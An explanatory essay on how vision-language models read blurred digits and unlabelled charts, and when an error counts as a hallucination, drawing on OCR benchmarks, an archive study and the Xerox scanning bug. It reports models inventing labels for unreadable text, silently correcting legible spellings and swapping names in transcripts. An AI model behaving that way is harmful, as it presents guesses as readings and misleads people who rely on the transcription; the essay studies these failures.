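# Partly legible text and approximate chart readings: when a model's reading counts as a hallucination

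## What makes a digit or a plotted value only partly readable?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use such models to transcribe the text in a photograph or scan, and to read charts, which means recovering the numbers behind the bars, lines or points. Whatever the model reports as seen in the image, whether a line of text or a single number, is its *reading*. A model that gives 8 for a blurred 3 has made a *misreading*, because it took marks that were in the image for the wrong character. If a model supplies a sentence where the page is blank, the error is usually called a *hallucination*, meaning content presented as read from the image that the image does not support. Researchers disagree about where misreading ends and hallucination begins, and the disagreement matters most when the image does not determine a single answer.

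Text is *partly legible* when a reader can narrow down what the characters are but can't identify all of them with certainty. An *unlabelled chart* has no printed data values, so readers have to estimate them from the positions of the marks against the axis. Some researchers call these charts "unannotated", as in *ChartAgent* (2025), a paper on a chart-reading system.

Partly legible documents turn up in ordinary work. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions with blurred or covered characters. In one prescription, the dosage unit is clear but the frequency is not. Archives have the same problem on a larger scale. The Berrutti Archive in Uruguay, which human-rights investigators rely on, holds over three million microfilmed pages, mostly from the military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. *When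 Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) argues that a transcription that silently corrects or completes such a page may be less useful than one with small recognition errors.

Chart reading matters because authors often publish a figure without the table behind it. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, interviewed five people who extract chart data at work. They included a graduate student gathering results for meta-analyses (studies that pool the findings of earlier studies), a financial analyst, and someone who used old charts to train models of disease progression. All five relied mainly on interactive tools such as WebPlotDigitizer, in which the user calibrates the axes and clicks on the marks by hand. This is slow, and four of the five had tried giving the whole chart to a vision-language model, which they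 found convenient but inaccurate.

### How an image loses a digit

In most typefaces a 3 and an 8 have nearly the same right side. They differ on the left, where the 8 closes its two loops and the 3 stays open, so anything that fills or hides the gaps in the 3 makes the two hard to tell apart. Beier, Bernard and Castet (2018), in *Numeral Legibility and Visual Complexity*, tested digit shapes in people's peripheral vision and concluded that 3 and 9 benefit from wide openings. Their experiment was on type design rather than bad scans, but the finding concerns the same strokes. Handwriting can cause other confusions, and *SurveyNet*, a paper on digitising survey forms, mentions the handwritten 1 that looks like a slash or a tick.

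Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours, so ink from the ends of a digit's strokes spreads into the gap between them. In *Quantifying the Effects of Image Degradation on LVLM Benchmark Results Systematically*, Urbanski and Peters blurred exam pages at 300 dots per inch in seven steps, from a radius of one pixel to seven. At seven pixels, about 0.6 millimetres on paper, they judged the text practically illegible to the human eye. The three models they tested, all from 2024, coped with light blur, but their errors rose steeply as the radius approached seven pixels.

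Low resolution removes detail earlier, when the camera or scanner records the page. If the gap in the 3 is narrower than one pixel, that pixel becomes a shade of grey, and no later processing can recover what made it grey. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (2025), a recognition system read as few as 2.2% of low-resolution number plates. The researchers then applied super-resolution, software that generates a larger and sharper image from a small one. Using five images of each plate, their two best methods got every character right on about 23% of plates filmed at 1280 × 960 pixels and about 60% of those filmed at 1920 × 1080.

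Sharpening is an unreliable fix, though. *LPLC* (2025), which introduces a dataset of number plates sorted by legibility, reports that the best general super-resolution tool tested improved recognition for only 647 of 11,027 plates. The tools also drew characters that were not in the original image. A model that faithfully transcribes such a plate will report a character that the tool added.

Compression can do the same thing, and the best-known case didn't involve AI. In 2013 David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox office machine and noticed that the copy labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* explains that the machine saved space by cutting the page into small patches, grouping those that looked alike, and reusing one patch for the whole group. When the matching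 was too loose, a 6 could become an 8. In one cost table, 65 became 85, and the 8 was perfectly crisp. Xerox confirmed the bug and issued fixes, and in March 2015 the German federal office for information security banned the image format involved, JBIG2, for archiving. Unlike blur, this kind of error gives the reader no visible reason to doubt the number, so a person or model could read the 85 correctly from the copy and still be wrong about the original page.

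Finally, a stamp, fold, glare or handwritten note can cover a stroke. The Berrutti scans have overlapping marks like these. They are also purely black and white, so a faint stroke has either become solid black or vanished.

These kinds of damage differ greatly in how much they affect models, even when they make a picture look equally bad. In *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) matched 18 kinds of degradation in strength on a standard measure of perceptual difference, then asked six models 100 questions about text-heavy images. On average, pixelation reduced the models' accuracy by 46% of its original level, and a blur resembling frosted glass reduced it by 45%. Contrast changes and fog each reduced it by 4%. The test scored answers to reasoning questions, not transcriptions, so the figures are only indirect evidence about reading. Still, the pattern is what one would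 expect if reading depends on the strokes, because fog mostly leaves the shapes of the characters intact.

A reader can guess an illegible letter from the rest of the word, but the characters around an illegible digit usually give no clue to it, as the abstract of *the legibility of numerals*, a talk on type design, points out. Gardella and colleagues make a similar point about names and dates. Some missing digits are still *recoverable*, meaning that someone can work them out from the rest of the image. On an invoice, for example, the line items may add up to the total, which makes it possible to calculate the missing digit. Whether a model should fill in such a digit without saying so is a separate question.

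### What limits a chart reading

A value on an undamaged chart can still be only partly readable if it isn't printed. The reader has to estimate it from where the top of the bar falls between the labelled ticks above and below it. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) describes this step as proportional estimation or interpolation between ticks. It is difficult for models. When He and colleagues drew the same 50 charts with and without printed values, the average *relative error* of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (the difference between its reading and the true value, divided by the true value) was under 2% with the values printed and over 7% without them.

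The length of an axis in pixels limits how precisely its values can be read. On an axis from 0 to 100 that is 40 pixels tall, one pixel covers 2.5 units, so bars of 47 and 48 may come out at the same height. In *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, Heer and Bostock (2010) showed online workers bar and line charts with a scale from 0 to 100, at heights of 40, 80, 160 and 320 pixels, and asked for a quick estimate of the difference between two marked values. Error was clearly higher at 40 pixels, with no significant difference between the other heights. This suggests that beyond about 80 pixels, the viewer's perception and patience limit accuracy, at least for quick judgements.

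Gridlines help by shortening the distance over which the reader has to interpolate, but they stop helping when they are too close together. On 40-pixel charts with a line every 10 units, the lines were only four pixels apart and error rose steeply, presumably because people lost track of which line belonged to which label. Heer and Bostock recommend at least eight pixels between lines.

### A few candidates or a continuous range

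Suppose an invoice prints a total of 1,438.50 and the 3 is blurred. The other characters are sharp. Assume that, given everything visible in the blurred patch, the digit is a 3 with probability 0.6, an 8 with probability 0.3 and a 5 with probability 0.1. (These are made-up numbers for illustration.) The total is then one of three amounts:

| Blurred digit | Invoice total | Assumed probability |
|---|---|---|
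| 3 | 1,438.50 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 1,488.50 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1,458.50 | 0.1 |

Suppose a bar's true height is 47, on an axis from 0 to 100 that is 400 pixels tall, with gridlines every 20 units. One pixel is 0.25 units and the gridlines are 80 pixels apart, so by Heer and Bostock's findings the chart should be easy to read. The top of the bar is 188 pixels above the baseline and 28 pixels above the gridline for 40, so a careful reader computes 40 + 20 × 28/80 and gets 47. But if the drawing software rounds to whole pixels, every value between 46.875 and 47.125 produces the same picture, and no reader can tell 47 from 47.1. In practice the uncertainty is wider, because someone who places the top of the bar five pixels too high will read 48.25.

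An unclear digit leaves a short list of candidates, while an unlabelled bar leaves a continuous range. Averaging the three invoice totals by their probabilities gives 1,455.50, which is certainly wrong because no candidate for the blurred digit produces it. Averaging several estimates of the bar, say 46, 47 and 48.5, gives a good reading. An approximate value is useful for the chart but of very little use for the invoice, because a customer who pays 1,458.50 or 1,488.50 has paid the wrong sum, even though the first is closer to the true total.

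Transcriptions and chart readings are also usually scored differently, though both are marked against a *reference answer*, the correct text or value. The standard measure for transcription is the *character error rate*, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the text, divided by the length of the reference. Misreading the 3 gives an error rate of one in eight, whether the model reads it as an 8 or a 5. A chart reading is normally scored by its relative error, often with a *tolerance*, the largest difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct.

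This split has exceptions. Charts also produce all-or-nothing errors, such as when a reader picks the wrong bar or mistakes a stacked bar's running total for the height of its top segment. Tick labels are themselves text, and on a low-resolution chart one blurred label can throw off every value read from the axis. If three digits of the invoice were blurred instead of one, with three candidates each, the short list would grow to 27, but it would still be a list of distinct readings.

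### Why raters have to decide

Much of what a model does with such images depends on how developers train it after its initial training on a large collection of images and text. A *rater*, who may be a person or another model, judges whether an answer about an image is correct, or which of two answers is better. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers commonly train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model scores each new answer, and training makes the first model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. The rater's reasons affect this training only if the score reflects them.

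Suppose a rater must label the model's answer, 1,438.50, as hallucinated or not. A rater who checks it against the reference answer will say it is not. But across many invoices blurred in the same way, a model that always picks the most likely digit will be wrong four times in ten, and in those cases the same rater will label the same behaviour on the same evidence as hallucinated. A rater who asks instead whether the image supports the answer has to decide how much support is enough, and 0.6 is neither clearly enough nor clearly too little. Two careful raters could reach opposite labels without either misreading anything. Readings of the bar need some tolerance, because a rater who insists on exactly 47 would have to fail 47.1, which the image cannot rule out. A yes-or-no label also cannot record *stated uncertainty*, such as "1,438.50, though the 3 may be an 8", or *abstention*, where the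 model declines to give a reading.

Using a fixed rule instead of a reward model still requires a decision about whether each character is readable. For KIE-HVQA, He and colleagues sorted characters into three classes. The model must transcribe clear characters, transcribe and flag as anomalous those that are partly obscured but still recognisable to a person, and leave a space for those that nobody could identify. To build the benchmark, the researchers had several large models judge whether each degraded character was visible. The rule therefore requires the model to transcribe the blurred 3 if it was classed as recognisable, but penalises the same answer as an invention if it was classed as unrecognisable. Neighbouring grades of legibility can also be hard to tell apart, and a classifier trained on the *LPLC* plates often confused them.

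This scheme does not fit the bar, because the bar's value is always partly readable. Anyone can see that it ends between 40 and 60, so a model that left the value blank would omit most of what the chart shows.

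## When is a wrong transcription a hallucination rather than a misreading?

Researchers who call a transcription a hallucination may mean that the text is false, that the image does not support it, or that the model presents it as certain when it shouldn't. *Dr.V* (2025), a framework for diagnosing errors in models that answer questions about video, uses the first meaning. It defines "OCR hallucination", where OCR stands for optical character recognition, as characters or words that are absent from the video or inconsistent with it. In one of its examples, a model reports a price of $148.88 as $149.98. By this standard, every misreading is also a hallucination.

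Gardella and colleagues found no consensus on how to identify hallucinations in OCR, so they chose a narrower working definition for their study of the Berrutti Archive. They call an error a hallucination if the text is linguistically plausible but the image contains no direct evidence for it or contradicts it. They also note that people who study language models tend to use the word for false or misleading answers that a model presents as fact, so that usage also depends on how certain the model appears.

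### Three criteria and one digit

Take again the invoice for 1,438.50, whose blurred digit is most likely a 3 but could be an 8 or a 5. On a second invoice with the same total, a stamp hides the digit completely and nothing else on the page helps to work it out. The three criteria give different verdicts on five possible answers:

| What the model writes | Is it false? | Does the image fail to support it? | Is it more certain than the image allows? |
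|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred digit: 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Blurred digit: 8 | Yes | Arguable | Yes |
| Blurred digit: 8, with a note that it may be a 3 | Yes | Arguable | No |
| Blurred digit: 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stamped digit: 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Falsity is the easiest criterion to apply, because a rater only has to compare the answer with the reference. Its weakness is that the label depends on luck. This is clearest with the stamped invoice, where a model that fills in a random digit will be right about one time in ten.

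Asking whether the image supports the digit gives the same verdict all ten times. The blurred 3 is harder to judge. If a rater accepts only the most likely digit, the 8 is unsupported. If the rater accepts any digit the visible marks allow, the 8 is a misreading and the 7 is a hallucination. The looser standard is closer to ordinary usage, since a person who squints at a smudge and picks the wrong candidate would usually be said to have misread it, not made it up.

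How certain an answer appears depends a lot on its form. In a plain transcription, a misread 8 and an invented 8 appear equally certain. If unwarranted certainty were enough to make a reading a hallucination, the label would cover nearly every ordinary OCR error, as well as the correct 3. Certainty works better as a separate question that the rater considers after deciding whether the image supports the digit.

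### What went wrong in the Uruguayan archive

Gardella and colleagues tested 17 systems on 175 page images that Uruguay's national human rights institution had cleared for release. They ran one system, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 18 entries. Fourteen entries were vision-language models and four were conventional OCR programs, which recognise characters without a large language model. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers used only models they could run on their own machines, which ruled out the leading commercial systems.

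If a system accepted free-form instructions, the researchers told it to preserve the original spelling, not to invent missing text, and to write "[ilegible]" only for unreadable text. They then compared each output with a reference transcription.

Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate, at 1.72%, but its mean was 11.17%. A few very inaccurate pages can raise the mean without much affecting the median. DocTR, the best of the conventional programs, had a median of 5.74% and a mean of 10.23%. The medians mostly support Gardella and colleagues' conclusion that vision-language models consistently beat conventional OCR, but DocTR had a lower mean than nine of the 14 vision-language entries, including Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode.

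The researchers then looked at the errors themselves and found four recurring types, though they did not count how often each occurred.

Some transcriptions were incomplete because a model skipped part of a page or got stuck repeating itself, often after a long row of dots. Skipped text is a serious loss in an archive, but it is not a hallucination by any of the three criteria, because the model gave no reading of it.

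Some models also corrected the original typist's spelling, which the researchers call orthographic normalisation. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode corrected the misspelt *avejas* to *abejas* (bees) but left *permamentes* as it was. Readers therefore can't assume that a transcription keeps all the original spelling or that the model has corrected every error.

Spurious additions were words or phrases that matched nothing on the page. They seemed particularly likely in badly damaged areas with no readable text, even though the prompt offered "[ilegible]" for such areas. Several models filled the same unreadable patch with different words, which suggests that the words came from language patterns each model had learned. Usable traces of letters should have made the answers more alike. Models also sometimes added names that weren't on the page to lists of people, even where the text was clear.

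The remaining type is semantic substitution, in which a model replaced a word with another that changed the meaning. It might swap one person's name for another's, or one country for another, and leave the rest of the sentence intact. In most of the examples, the original word was clearly legible. These errors are the hardest to catch by reading the transcription because the result is fluent, and they barely change the character error rate.

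So the definition covers two different failures. The model can add false text where the page is too damaged to read, or it can replace a clearly legible name with a different one. A better scan might prevent the first failure, but it would do little to prevent the second.

### Correcting text that is perfectly legible

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, isolated the second failure by using undamaged images. They took 1,455 documents of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters in each, and rendered the altered text as clean pages. The altered text was the reference answer, so a faithful system had to reproduce the mistakes.

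They altered words in three ways: shuffling the inner letters ("standard" became "sdanartd"), replacing every letter at random ("xkpmewqi"), or swapping in letters of similar shape ("stsndord"). Because Chinese has no spaces between words, they used only the last two methods for Chinese text.

The researchers then checked how often a wrong answer was simply the original word. These are the English results for shuffled words, for six of the 15 systems:

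| System | Shuffled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (conventional) | 0.69% | 0% |
| docTR (conventional) | 0.80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.37% | 24% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 59% |

The last column is a share of errors, although the paper sometimes describes it as a share of all altered words. Multiplying the two columns suggests that olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for documents, silently corrected about 3% of the shuffled words, and Qwen3.5-4B less than 1%. In a separate test, the researchers highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it. The model restored the original word in 4.9% of the shuffled cases and 6.0% of the similar-shape cases. It never restored a word that had been replaced with random letters, presumably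 because a string like "xkpmewqi" gives no clue that the original was "standard".

Conventional OCR was least affected overall by the alterations to the English pages. Its word error rate (like the character error rate, but counted in words) rose by less than 0.8 percentage points, while the rates for general-purpose vision-language models rose by as much as 6.9 points. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, with a rise of at most 0.23 points, so silent correction is common among these models but not inevitable. The advantage of conventional OCR also depends on the language, since Tesseract got about 40% of words wrong on unaltered Korean pages.

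The altered words also led to errors in the words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.93% of the *unaltered* words wrong on pages with shuffled words.

Lee and colleagues looked inside Qwen3-VL-4B and found evidence that the model had detected the odd spelling. At several stages of processing, it gave more weight to the part of the image with the altered word than to the same place on the original page. Corrections were more likely when the model's internal representation of the altered word remained close to that of the original. Nearly all the corrections of shuffled words came from the quarter of cases where the two were most alike. Lee and colleagues also told two models to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing. This removed roughly a third to a half of the added errors but slightly increased errors on clean pages.

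Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found a similar contrast in Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they jumbled the characters of printed lines, the character error rates of five vision-language models rose by 11 to 42 percentage points, compared with 3 to 6 for two conventional systems. The researchers caution that the models may have been correcting the text or may have had trouble with unfamiliar sequences.

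Photographs of signs raise the same problem. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, changed MOTEL on a sign to MMOTEL, and PULL to PULLa, but models still gave the original words. They call this "semantic hallucination", a plausible answer that the image contradicts. To measure it, they assembled 1,730 questions about text in photographs, including text that is hard to guess from meaning, such as isolated numbers and incomplete words. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 45.3 out of 100, against 96.8 for people.

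That gap is large, but the score is not a hallucination rate. It counts all wrong answers alike, and the set also includes covered and low-contrast text, which a model may misread without hallucinating. When the researchers looked for the internal causes of hallucination, they treated the first part of an answer that differed from the reference as the hallucinated part. So although the study defines hallucination as coming from language expectations, it identified hallucinations by checking whether the text was wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model, so its score is weak evidence about current systems.

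### Can the same line be drawn for digits?

Gardella and colleagues call it a traditional recognition error when a system reads an "e" as a "c" on a degraded page, and a hallucination when it produces a word that fits the context but isn't on the page. The misreading can be told from a hallucination because "c" looks like "e" and "thc" doesn't fit the sentence where "the" belongs. An invented word does fit its sentence, but it need not resemble anything in the image.

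The second clue is mostly missing for digits, because a wrong digit is usually as plausible as the right one. A total of 1,438.50 is no more natural than 1,488.50 or 1,478.50. Years are one exception. A page from the dictatorship is far more likely to be dated 1976 than 1676, and a model could correct a typist's slip in a date much as it corrects a misspelt word. Lee and colleagues left numbers unaltered, so their study offers no direct evidence on this. Their random strings are probably the nearest comparison to an invoice total, because neither has an obvious correct form. If so, silent correction should be rare in such numbers, and most errors should have another cause.

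The remaining test is resemblance. A rater could call reading a 3 as an 8 a misreading and reading a 3 as a 7 a hallucination. In *Improving OCR Accuracy Through Multi-Classifier Verification of Visually Similar Characters* (2026), 169 of 314 errors by three OCR engines (54%) were swaps within a list of look-alike pairs. The other 145 included missing characters and pairs that ran together, such as "rn" read as "m", so a swap outside the list is weak evidence that the engine made something up.

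The test can also mistake inventions for misreadings. Suppose a rater accepts 5, 8 and 9 as look-alikes of 3. A model that ignored the image and wrote one of the nine wrong digits at random would produce a look-alike a third of the time, and the rater would count those inventions as misreadings. A single label can also cover both kinds of error. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), a test of OCR across many writing systems, uses "cross-script hallucination" for any output in the wrong script. Some of the swaps it records follow visual resemblance, while others only reflect which scripts dominate the training data.

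A rater can say more when the number of digits changes. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a clean page on which a system added a digit to a software timeout, making it ten times longer. If no mark on the page corresponds to the extra digit, it is a spurious addition in Gardella and colleagues' sense, although a system might also produce it by reading one zero twice. On another clean page, a system read a score correctly but assigned it to a neighbouring skill. Neither "misreading" nor "hallucination" describes this error of location very well.

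The definition is also unclear about errors on sharp digits. If a 3 is perfectly clear and the model writes 8, the answer is plausible but contradicts the image, so the error meets the definition of a hallucination. Yet it resembles the confusion of "e" and "c", which Gardella and colleagues class as a recognition error when degradation causes it. Their definition leaves open what to call the same confusion when the image is not degraded. The similar-shape words in Lee and colleagues' study are ambiguous in the same way. A model that turns "stsndord" into "standard" may have corrected the spelling or misread the letters.

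A more direct test is whether the image influenced the answer. Karamolegkou and colleagues compared the probability a model gave to each piece of its output with and without the image, a difference they call image gain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model writes 8 for the blurred digit, with a probability of 0.7 when it has the image and 0.1 when it doesn't. The image made the 8 more likely, so this is a misreading. If the model instead writes 7 with a probability of 0.4 either way, the image didn't make the 7 more likely. This test needs no judgement about plausibility, and it would also identify the lucky guess on the stamped invoice. For a single digit, it would be better to blank out just that digit, since removing the whole image also removes the rest of the invoice.

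Their results on Greek text show that a fluent wrong word can come from the image, even though it looks like an invention. In olmOCR-2-7B, errors that replaced one real word with another depended less on the image than errors that confused similar letters, as one would expect if the model supplied the words from context. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the real-word errors depended more on the image than the letter confusions did.

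Measuring image gain, however, requires access to a model's internal probabilities and a second run without the image, and the researchers could measure it on only three of their five models. A high gain also doesn't make an answer reasonable, because a model may respond strongly to a smudge and still pick a digit that the smudge rules out. A rater with only the image and the answer can check whether the visible marks allow the digit, but often can't tell how the model arrived at it.

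Whether an error is a hallucination or a misreading doesn't matter to someone paying an invoice. *FinCriticalED* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of financial documents, scores each fact as preserved or not, whatever caused the error. Transcribing (1,200), which accountants use for a negative amount, as 1,200 is wrong either way. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) similarly argues for judging financial OCR as a way of recovering evidence and not only as transcription. The cause matters mainly to whoever has to fix the system, because a sharper scan or a better image encoder may correct misreadings, but a model that overrides clear text needs different training or instructions.

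### The Xerox copies

The Xerox copying fault of 2013 did the same kind of harm without a language model, and Kriesel had switched off the machine's text recognition. He reports that the fault swapped characters that were small but perfectly readable on the original, and he disputes the common description of it as affecting only blurred or tiny print.

He scanned the same construction plan three times on one model of machine and got different wrong room sizes each time. The wrong figure in the cost table was noticed because such tables usually list numbers in ascending order. In response, Higham (2014), in *A New Source of Data Errors*, added scanning and photocopying to his list of ways errors get into data.

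The cause was a misreading, since the software treated a 6 and an 8 as the same shape, but the crisp result looks like an invention. Compression of this kind can be safe if the software also stores the differences between each original patch and its replacement. Xerox's software seems not to have stored them, so nobody can recover the lost digit from the scan. Kriesel concludes that such a scan can't prove what the original contained, even where no swap occurred.

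Suppose a vision-language model transcribes the altered cost table and writes 85, as the copy shows, where the paper original has 65. If any false output counts as a hallucination, the model has hallucinated, even though it read every mark correctly. But the image supports the 85, so by the standard of support the model made no error and the scanner is at fault. This second standard is fairer to the model and safer for training, because penalising the 85 would train the model not to transcribe clear print as it appears. The reference answer for a transcription should therefore come from the image the model received, even when someone still has the paper.

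## May a model fill in text that it cannot see?

A model can recover a digit hidden by a stamp if the rest of the invoice determines it. Suppose a stamp covers one digit of a total, leaving 1,4_8.50, and the three line items above it are legible as 620.00, 518.50 and 300.00. They add up to 1,438.50, so a model that writes 3 has made a sound inference from the page. Without the line items, the 3 would be a guess, but the transcription would look the same.

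### Weighing the marks against the context

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence into a probability, separates what a reader sees at the damaged spot from what the reader would expect there anyway. For one damaged character it is:

P(character | marks, context) ∝ P(marks | character) × P(character | context)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the character's fit to the image, meaning how likely a printed 3, for example, would be to leave these marks after blurring. The second is its fit to the context, meaning how likely a 3 would be at this spot before anyone looked at the marks. A reader multiplies the two factors for every candidate, then scales the results to add up to 1. The formula assumes that the marks depend only on the character printed there and not on the rest of the page, which is reasonable for blur or a stamp.

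The marks in the earlier blurred total fit a 3, an 8 and a 5 in the ratio 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.1. Suppose that 99% of invoices have a total that matches their line items, and that the other 1% have a wrong tens digit, with all nine wrong digits equally likely (about 0.001 each). For comparison, suppose that another invoice has no line items, so a model has only a tendency learned from its training data, where a 5 appeared in this position 12% of the time and a 3 and an 8 each 10% of the time. These figures are also invented.

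| Digit | Fit to the marks | Fit to the line items | Probability with line items | Fit to habit | Probability with habit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.10 | 59% |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.001 | under 0.1% | 0.10 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.001 | under 0.1% | 0.12 | 12% |

With the line items, the 3 scores 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.594 and the other two digits together score less than 0.001, so the habit barely changes the result. The contrast is starker under a stamp, because all ten digits fit the marks equally well and the choice depends on context alone. The line items still give the 3 a probability of 99%, while a model that follows its habit writes 5 and is right 12% of the time.

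Past patterns are sometimes a stronger guide to a number. Suppose a supplier has billed 1,488.50 every month for a year. Before looking at the new invoice, a model familiar with those bills gives the 8 a probability of 90%, and the 3 and the 5 a probability of 5% each. Combined with the marks, that makes the 8 about 89% likely. This may be a sensible bet on the amount, but it is a poor reading, because the model would probably give the old total in the month when the supplier changed the price, when an accurate reading matters most.

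Under Bayes' rule, the line items and the old bills both count as context. But the line items are in the image and concern this particular invoice, so anyone with the page can repeat the sum. They can still mislead, because an invoice may include a discount or a delivery charge, and the model may have misread an item. If the items added up to 1,478.50, the sum would point to a 7, which the blurred marks rule out. The 3, 8 and 5 would then fit the line items equally badly, so their probabilities would return to 60%, 30% and 10%. The sum would no longer help to choose the digit, but it would show that something on the page, or in the model's reading of it, was wrong.

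Is the filled-in 3 a hallucination? The image as a whole supports it, although the marks under the stamp do not. If the model also labels the digit as calculated, it isn't presenting the 3 as something it read. A 3 filled in only from habit has no support in the image.

### Do models weigh evidence in this way?

In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) gave four small open models a question, an image supporting one answer and a passage supporting another. They blurred the image in steps, replaced more and more of the passage with random words, and measured how strongly each model preferred one answer to the other.

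They expressed these preferences as log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. On this scale the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition, so a Bayesian reader's preference is the sum of the evidence from the image, the evidence from the passage and the reader's initial preference. Barua and colleagues allowed each model one fixed weight for images and another for text. They fitted the weights on cases with at most one damaged source, then predicted the models' preferences when both were damaged. The predictions accounted for 80% to 86% of the variation in three of the models and 69% in the fourth, Google's Gemma 3. The weights make the observers "biased". On scanned documents, for example, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two-thirds as much weight as images.

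Mild blur was enough to move Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the passage's answer on those documents, while the change was more gradual on photographs, as one would expect if blur destroys fine print first. The result bears only indirectly on the invoice, because the passage came from outside the image and contradicted it by design, and the researchers did not vary the models' prior expectations, which correspond to habit. But it does suggest why a model might shift from reading to guessing without any sign in its answer. As the image contributes less to the sum, the rest contributes relatively more, and the model still produces an answer of the same form.

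### What models do with an unreadable label

*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (Oamen, Osei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave differently when hidden text is recoverable than when it isn't. Its benchmark, SciFigBench, has 250 figures from 187 scientific papers: 99 bar charts, 99 line plots and 52 pie charts. An OCR program located the text in each figure, GPT-4o proposed pieces to hide, and human annotators confirmed or replaced each choice. The researchers then greyed and blurred that text until it was completely unreadable.

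This produced 228 unrecoverable targets and 215 recoverable ones. In one bar chart, the unrecoverable target was the name of a dataset, which a reader could not infer from the rest of the figure. The recoverable target in the same chart was a number printed next to a bar, which a reader could work out from the axis. Other recoverable targets included legend labels, which a reader could identify by matching colours.

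The researchers asked eight models questions that depended on the hidden text, such as which label appeared in the second legend entry, without hinting that anything was wrong with the image. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply contained any doubt, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was right. The table also scores, from 0 to 100, how well each model described the undamaged figures.

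| Model | Description score | Admitted doubt about unrecoverable text | Share of guesses that were right for recoverable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 7% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 14% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 15% |

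GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described figures almost equally well but behaved very differently when the answer was unrecoverable. GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of these cases. In one figure, the hidden label was "Academic Funding", and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the chart. Gemini's rate of expressing doubt was 71%, according to the paper's abstract, main text and results table, although one figure caption gives 90%.

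GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of its replies and admitted that the label was obscured in 8%, so at least 4% of its replies admitted this and still suggested what the label might be. Oamen and colleagues count every specific answer as a fabrication, even if it is hedged or correct. Their 96% therefore measures how often the model answered, and a rater who accepts openly tentative guesses would report a slightly lower hallucination rate.

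When the text was unrecoverable, only 5% to 14% of the models' guesses were right, compared with 14% to 66% when it was recoverable. The models evidently used the rest of the figure, and the stronger ones used it better. These percentages count only the guesses each model made, not all the hidden labels, so a model could raise its percentage by guessing only when the answer was easy. Even so, about a third of Gemini's guesses were wrong on text that annotators had judged recoverable, so a model can fail to work out an answer even when the image provides enough information.

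The form of the request also affected the results. GPT-5.2 admitted doubt about the unrecoverable text in 23% of cases when the researchers asked for a general description of the figure, compared with 8% when they asked a direct question. They suggest that training models to be helpful makes them answer direct questions outright. That would fit GPT-5.2's results, but Gemini admitted doubt more often in direct answers (71%) than in descriptions (59%).

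Instructions may matter more. A different set of questions asked for information that the chart did not contain, such as the statistical significance of a difference, and the prompt told the models to say clearly if something was not in the figure. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 out of 1 on those questions for declining to make something up. So the 8% may partly measure what GPT-5.2 does when it hasn't been told that it may refuse.

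GPT-4o is a questionable judge of invented content. Human raters found invented content in 30 of 120 figure descriptions, and GPT-4o flagged only two of those 30. Judging the answers about blurred labels should be easier, because GPT-4o was told which text was hidden and what it said, but the researchers did not check those judgments against human ratings. They ran each test once, between March and May 2026, and warn that providers may change the commercial models, so the exact percentages may not hold for later versions.

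### How editors mark damaged text

Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions and papyri have long had to decide what to print where they cannot read the original. Since the early 1930s, many have used the Leiden system, a set of signs that papyrologists agreed on at a congress in that city. Editors who work digitally often use the tags of the Text Encoding Initiative, or TEI. TEI's *Representation of Primary Sources* covers printed matter as well as manuscripts and inscriptions, so the same tags could be applied to an invoice:

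| State of the digit | Leiden system | TEI tag |
|---|---|---|
| Some marks remain, but they fit more than one digit | 1,43̣8.50 (dot below) | unclear |
| The digit is lost, but the editor can restore it | 1,4[3]8.50 | supplied |
| The digit is lost and the editor cannot restore it | 1,4[.]8.50 | gap |

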